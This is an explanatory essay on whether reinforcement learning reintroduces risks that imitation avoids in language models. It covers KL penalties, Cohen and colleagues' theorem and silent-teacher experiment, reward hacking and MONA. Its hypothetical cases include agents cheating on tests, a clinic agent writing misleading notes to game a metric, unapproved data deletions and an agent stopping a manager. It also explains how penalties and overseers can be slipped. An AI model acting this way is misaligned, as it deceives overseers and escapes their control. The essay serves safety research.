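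However, the model didn't become more coherent. Douglas and colleagues measured how much its choice of moves changed when they asked it to win. The change would be zero in a fully coherent model, which would already play to win. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 nats to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This shows that a model can play better without becoming more coherent, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only after unlimited retraining.

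### The world has to answer

Training a model on its own output isn't enough if the model also writes the outcomes. In the stock trader's case, there are three kinds of record that developers could use:

| Who trades | Where the result comes from | Trades followed by a profit |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The market | 100% |
| The model | The model's own prediction | 100% |
| The model | The market | 50% |

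If the model writes the full record of an imaginary trade, including the result, it will write that it made a profit, because it predicts one. Training on such records teaches it nothing new, which is why Ortega and colleagues warned against retraining language models on their own text.

The benefit of RL therefore depends on where the reward comes from. When a model writes a program, the tests pass or fail regardless of what the model predicted. When it writes an essay about a paper by "Maxwell", nothing reveals that the name is wrong unless someone checks it. A second copy of the model is a weak check because it may accept the name too.

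### Why reasoning models pass one test and fail another

A model can only learn how its own actions turn out in situations like those it meets in training. This may explain why reasoning models, which developers train by RL to think at length before they answer, do well in one of the experiments and badly in another.

In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning on didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. RL may train a model to produce a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes its earlier reasoning. They found some support for the second reason, because removing old turns also helped models that didn't use reasoning. Telling models to check their previous answers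 didn't reliably solve the problem.

But o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, did no better than the others when the request arrived in pieces, keeping only 64% and 61% of their original scores. RL on mathematics and programming usually starts from a complete problem, so a model gets little practice at noticing that it guessed wrong about what the user wanted. Reasoning may even make this worse, since in their tests these models wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

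Newer models do better but still have the problem. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost the least when the request arrived in pieces, dropping 0.14 and 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures may overstate the problem in normal use, because the researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

### What a rater knows and a reward model does not

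When no automatic check is available, developers often train a *reward model* to predict how human raters would judge an answer, and use its predictions as the reward. But the reward model is also trained on people's decisions, and those people may have known things that aren't in its input.

Suppose raters look up the author of each paper. They approve answers that name the right person, reject answers that name the wrong one, and approve half of the answers that admit not knowing. The answers come from well-informed writers, who are right 95% of the time when they give a name. The reward model's input includes the answers but not what the raters looked up, so it learns to predict 95% approval for any plausible name and 50% for an admission of ignorance.

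Suppose developers then use the reward model to train a model whose guesses are right only 20% of the time. The reward model scores each guess at 0.95 and each admission of ignorance at 0.5, so training favours guessing. The raters would have approved 20% of the guesses and 50% of the admissions. The reward model makes the same mistake as a deluded imitator, because it treats a name as evidence that the writer knew the author.

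Developers can correct this by having raters judge answers from the model they are training. The reward model then learns that these guesses are usually wrong, and training favours admitting ignorance. Developers need new ratings as the model changes, because its guesses may become more or less reliable. But new ratings won't help if the raters can't look up the author either. If they approve of a confidently stated name 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, training will favour guessing even if every guess is wrong.

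## Does reinforcement learning bring back the risks that imitation was meant to avoid?

Training a model further on its own actions can remove self-delusion, but Douglas and colleagues also prove that one version of this retraining leads to an optimal policy. Such a policy takes whatever actions make success most likely, which imitation was supposed to prevent. The two effects come from different training data, so developers could correct a model's beliefs without making it an optimiser. In practice, they use reinforcement learning to make models more successful, and the safety of the result depends on what keeps it close to human behaviour.

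### Correcting beliefs without selecting for success

To remove the delusion, Douglas and colleagues train the model on all its own attempts, including the failures. But in their proof about optimal policies, they keep only the successful ones.

Suppose a model chooses at random between two actions. Action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 30% of the time. One round of retraining would have these effects:

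| Attempts kept for retraining | Chance of choosing A | Predicted success of A | Predicted success of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Successes only | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Training on all attempts makes the model's predictions accurate without changing its choices. Training only on successes makes it choose A more often, and a second round would raise A's share of its choices to 90%. But if the model also predicts outcomes, it will predict that every action succeeds, because its training data contains no failures. The stock trader would have the same problem if developers discarded its losing trades, since every remaining record would end in a profit and its false belief would survive.

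Curing the delusion therefore doesn't require selection for success, and selection can even preserve the delusion. Counterfactual teaching also cures it without a reward.

Developers still have to watch how the model behaves while they collect its attempts. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, Douglas and colleagues asked the model to win, recorded its games and trained it on them. They then tested it without asking it to win. After two rounds of training, its score when moving first had risen from 0.57 to 0.77. Its score when moving second, which it had never done in the recorded games, stayed at about 0.32. The model had learned to imitate its own attempts to win, so it now played to win by default.

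### How rewarded systems go wrong

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces everything people want to a single number or a pass-or-fail check, and training then optimises this substitute.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues give two examples from outside language modelling. Researchers who tried to teach a simulated humanoid to walk got bizarre movements. Systems that choose links on social media got more clicks, but also affected people in ways their designers didn't intend.

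Language models make it harder to tell what caused a behaviour. Before RL begins, they learn from a vast amount of human writing, some of which describes cheating. Researchers can attribute a behaviour to RL only if they compare the model before and after RL. Cohen and colleagues cite one controlled experiment, by Gao and colleagues, that used two rewards that agreed closely on the original model's outputs. Training on the simpler reward at first improved the model's score on the better one, but that score fell as the model moved further from the original.

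### Holding a rewarded model close to an imitator

This result suggests a compromise in which developers reward the model but penalise it for moving away from the imitator it started as. The usual objective is

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ imitator),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the imitator, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the best possible policy under this objective. It gives an output y with reward r(y) a probability proportional to

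(imitator's probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose an imitator cheats on a programming task once in 1,000 attempts. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The formula gives:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of attempts in which the best policy cheats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

If the imitator gave cheating a probability of exactly zero, the share would be zero for any β. The penalty therefore rules out an action completely only if the imitator already gives it zero probability.

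### Small errors that an optimiser can use

Real imitators rarely assign any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator assigns it a probability of one in a million. This error adds about a millionth of a nat to the imitator's training loss, so training hardly corrects it. If reinforcement learning then produces a model that always takes the action, that model's KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, while its divergence from the people is infinite.

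The gap arises because imitation and the KL penalty measure divergence in opposite directions. Imitation ensures that the imitator assigns enough probability to what people do, while the penalty keeps the rewarded model from doing things to which the imitator assigns very low probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that both divergences can be arbitrarily small while the rewarded model's divergence from human behavior is infinite.

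Their main theorem shows how a capable agent could exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates people well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, and then maximises reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the recordings can't have changed their relative weights.

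The extra length, Δ, covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, some code for planning and a number that sets when the planner stops searching. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) once the event occurs. An agent that adopts the behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats, over its whole life. If Δ were 30, the imitator would start maximising reward with a probability of about one in a billion, while a rewarded agent could do so reliably with a divergence of about 21 nats.

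A pure imitator would almost never act on such a hypothesis, so the theorem doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators probably wouldn't cause extinction. Adding a search for reward creates the danger, because the search finds the possibility that random sampling would miss.

More recordings of people barely help, because they can only make new events harder to describe, and simple new events never run out. The billionth step of an agent's life, for example, is new when it arrives and takes very few bits to specify. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could copy people until such an event, using none of its allowed divergence from the imitator, and then use all of it.

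The theorem doesn't show that real systems will do this. No computer can run the ideal imitator, nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case, and the agent has to be clever enough to find the strategy. The danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward would be bad for people.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and an RL agent built on the same base model played the teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a small sentiment model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

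The usual penalty per token was hard to tune. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a good strategy, while a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation and designed its network so that it could not exceed that budget. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the latter because it had learned too little.

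The agents learned to stay silent. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns also left room for more turns, each with its own reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that switch, and the agent was silent less reliably.

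In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agents were therefore probably further from human behaviour than from the model trained to imitate it.

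The experiment isolates the effect of RL well, because the agent and its baseline share the same base model, and the larger budget made the behaviour worse. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since the researchers deliberately used a crude reward and trained few agents. The agents' silence is also a minor failure. The experiment shows that RL can find and amplify a simple, inhuman pattern within a tight budget, but not that it produces agents that plan.

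### Each silence makes the next one cheaper

Most of the agent's KL divergence from the imitator came in the first few turns, and further silence added almost none. Self-delusion explains why, although Cohen and colleagues do not describe it that way. After the teacher had been silent for a few turns, the imitator predicted more silence, as it would have if the teacher were a person. But the silence came from an agent seeking reward, so it wasn't evidence about any person.

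Suppose an imitator assigns a 1% chance to a teacher who never speaks and a 99% chance to one who always does. The agent's first silence adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. The imitator treats that silence as evidence about the teacher and becomes certain that the teacher never speaks, so nine more silences add nothing. If it didn't count the agent's actions as evidence, every silence would add 4.6 nats, and ten would add 46. A limit of 20 nats would then allow only four silences.

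The theorem relies on the same effect. In its set-up, the agent's beliefs change only with observations, so the agent isn't deluded about its environment. But the imitator that is supposed to restrain it treats every past action as the demonstrator's. This is why the agent incurs Δ only once and not at every step.

An imitator that treated the agent's actions as interventions would restrain long departures from human behaviour much more strongly. It would do little to prevent a single disastrous action, because the penalty for that action would be the same either way.

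### Actions that people take for a reason

Hidden information weakens the penalty even when the imitator is perfect. In the database example, staff delete data in 30% of cases, always after a manager approves by phone, but the recordings leave out the calls. Each unapproved deletion by an agent therefore adds only ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to the penalty. A limit of 10 nats would allow eight of them. The power-grid operators cut off a district once in 10,000 shifts, so a needless blackout would add 9.2 nats, which is also within the limit.

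The penalty measures how unusual an action looks in the visible record, so it can't show whether the action was justified if the record omits the justification.

### Regularising to an imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. Its probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, provided the demonstrator is among its candidates, so the penalty for moving away from the imitator is at least as large as the penalty for moving away from the demonstrator would be.

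In the earlier driving example, the two candidates assigned probabilities of 5% and 30% to accelerating. If the second is the true driver, the penalty for an agent that always accelerates should be 1.2 nats. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability, 5%, which raises the penalty to 3.0 nats. The penalty for an action the driver would never take is infinite, so no finite limit on the penalty would allow it.

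Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent may find no action that the constraint allows, in which case it has to ask a person. Nobody knows how to run the method at a practical scale, and the researchers are reluctant to recommend a group of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the constraint to limit how far the system can surpass people.

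The method doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasons either. The staff do delete data in 30% of cases, so a guarantee based on their visible behaviour allows deletion with the same small penalty.

Some readers who discussed the work of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong objected to the basic idea. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something that person couldn't do. Another argued that people can judge results beyond their own abilities, and would happily reward a cure for malaria even if it came from steps no person would have taken. A third doubted that reward extends further than behaviour, since anyone who can predict which future outcomes deserve a reward can probably also predict what normal behaviour would look like.

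The malaria example is persuasive about usefulness but not about safety. A cure reached by strange steps could cause harm that the reward doesn't measure, and the constraint exists to prevent such steps.

### How much the penalty matters in practice

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were RL agents with a KL penalty. This is no longer true. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3's developers use neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert's own group trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has no penalty.

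Lambert gives two reasons why this may be less reckless than it sounds. Automatic checks, such as software tests, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. RL also tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty, because it learns from outputs the model already produces. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on visual navigation, then changed how the instructions expressed directions. RL raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. But this is only a tendency, and in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the teacher's behaviour got worse even under a fairly tight limit.

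Whether a penalty works also depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, in which they are less rare. Suppose one output in a million has a reward that is too high by a million points. A model that learns to produce such outputs once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 1,000 points with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, and needn't be any more useful. If the one-in-a-million error were only 14 points, the same change would raise the average by 0.014 points.

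Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can make usefulness arbitrarily high. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may not. Their result is only partly reassuring, because the silent teacher's reward could not exceed 1 for any reply.

One participant in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* thinks the KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence. On this view, it keeps the text fluent but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can reason its way to cheating in natural prose. This is only an intuition, but it fits the theorem, in which an agent incurs the penalty only once when it changes plan.

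### Comparing where the agent ends up

Small changes in each action can take an agent somewhere its demonstrator would never go. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalises differences in the *occupancy measure*, or how often the agent visits each situation. In four realistic environments and a simple grid world, this penalty could prevent reward hacking while still improving the true reward.

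A later test was less favourable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested whether any penalty strength would rank a truly better policy above both the original policy and one that hacks the reward. It covered four grid worlds, with ten training runs each. The table shows how often such a strength existed, for KL divergence and two ways of choosing actions.

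| Environment | Soft-Q | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

A penalty on distance is the same for an improvement and a hack if both move the agent equally far from its starting point. In two of the environments, no penalty strength worked.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead changes the reward, training the reward model to give low estimates for unfamiliar outputs. Removing the KL penalty made the results much worse with an ordinary reward model, but the penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. Without the penalty, the method relies entirely on the reward model to detect when its own estimates are too high.

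### Does RL create new behaviour or select from old behaviour?

A more optimistic argument is that RL barely changes what a model can do. If RL only makes some of the imitator's existing behaviour more frequent, the resulting model might keep most of the imitator's limits.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better with many. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

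A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can turn that 1% into reliable success, but it can also nearly eliminate the model's rare successes on other problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning didn't introduce fundamentally new reasoning, whereas imitating a stronger teacher model did.

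Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RL then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, using the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base model's success, at least on material this easy.

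Later work mostly supports the view that, in mathematics, RL selects among solutions the base model can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning. The practitioners' account *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered best-of-64 accuracy by about three points.

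Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, identified more precisely where RL changes a model's output. RL raised their model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the RL model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%.

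Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The model may treat the word as evidence of a careful writer and continue accordingly. If so, treating a planted word as evidence can sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues found that later choices mattered more. The replaced tokens also nearly doubled the length of the solutions, although the base model still wrote 96% of each one. A model can therefore stay close to an imitator at most tokens and still behave quite differently overall.

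### Where RL does seem to add something

Ordinary RL can't reward a solution that the model never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal, and claims that training on a suitable sequence of problems overcomes this. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) introduced a benchmark of problems that base models fail in 1,024 attempts, and found that the RL methods of its time made only modest gains on it.

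Artificial tasks give clearer evidence of new behaviour. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images had to navigate mazes. On harder mazes, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts, but after RL it solved about 10% of those with two turns. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained in stages completely solved a family of synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

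Agents that use tools are more relevant to safety because they can combine several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. They tested 100 questions in which the second search depended on the result of the first. With up to 64 attempts at each question, the RL agent solved 81, the original model solved 77, and a model trained to imitate expert searches solved 73.

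The RL agent solved five questions that the original could not, and lost one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time, so the evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities is weak. The evidence that RL outperformed imitation is stronger, since the RL agent solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, and the imitator solved only one that the RL agent couldn't. Zhai and colleagues attribute the RL agent's advantage over the imitator to its own exploration. Hidden information may also have contributed, because they built the expert searches from notes that identified the relevant paragraphs. The imitator therefore learned from an expert who already knew where to look.

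The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem. Even if RL only selects from a base model's outputs, the rare ones include things no sensible person would do, and the silent teacher was probably one of them. Selection limits a rewarded model to what the imitator might produce in a very large number of attempts, which is far less reassuring than a limit to what the imitator usually does. If RL also adds new behaviour, as the mazes suggest, even this limit disappears.

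### Rewarding one step at a time

Some designs leave the reward in place but shorten the period over which the agent pursues it. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on

immediate reward + an overseer's approval.

The approval expresses how much the overseer expects the action to help later. Results that arrive later don't affect it.

Suppose an agent at a clinic leaves a misleading note in a patient's file on Monday, so that the software counts the patient as recovered on Friday. In ordinary RL, Friday's reward would reinforce Monday's behaviour. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for the note only according to what the overseer thinks of it on Monday. The agent has no reason to learn a plan the overseer can't understand, because carrying it out brings no extra reward or approval.

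Counterfactual teaching has a similar safeguard, since it prevents a penalty at a late step from influencing an earlier choice. But MONA can teach things that imitation can't. The staff member who already has approval for a deletion never asks for it, so an imitator doesn't learn to ask. Under MONA, an overseer who sees that the agent lacks approval can reward it for asking.

The method's safety depends on the overseer. An agent could still take a single step that merely looks useful, and *MONA* describes this as an easier problem that it accepts in exchange for preventing multi-step hacks. The overseer must also recognise a good action before its results arrive, so the agent will not learn any strategy whose value only becomes clear later. This limitation will matter most on the long, difficult projects for which developers want RL.

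In the teacher experiment, a short horizon would remove one motive for silence, because an agent that cared only about the student's next reply would gain nothing by making room for more replies. It might still choose silence if everything it could say led to a reply worth less than 0.5.

### The misinformed imitator and the informed optimiser

The database example lets us compare the two failures directly. Suppose 100 deletion requests arrive and the manager approves 30. The imitator copies the staff. The rewarded agents earn one point per deletion, because the company wants to save storage. One of them also has a KL penalty (β = 0.5) for diverging from the imitator.

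| System | Unapproved deletions without phone records | Unapproved deletions with phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 21 | 0 |
| Rewarded agent | 70 | 70 |
| Rewarded agent with a KL penalty | 53 | 0 |

Without the records, the imitator deletes data in 30% of cases, chosen at random, and 70% of those deletions lack approval. The records eliminate these unapproved deletions. They make no difference to the agent that only seeks reward, because it already has the information that approval is missing, and approval doesn't affect its reward.

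The records help the penalised agent by improving the imitator. Once the imitator has the records of the calls, it gives unapproved deletions zero probability, so the penalty rules them out. A company that wants the benefits of RL therefore has good reason to give the imitator the missing information first.

But the rate is zero only if the imitator is perfect. If the imitator assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an unapproved deletion, the penalised agent would make such a deletion in 0.07% of unapproved cases. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it would do so in 69% of them.

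The imitator's 21 mistakes are serious but limited, because the imitator deletes no more often than the staff did. The rewarded agent's mistakes depend on which actions it can discover. If it learned that it was losing points because the manager was restoring the deleted data, it would have a reason to stop the manager, whereas an imitator would have that reason only if the staff did.
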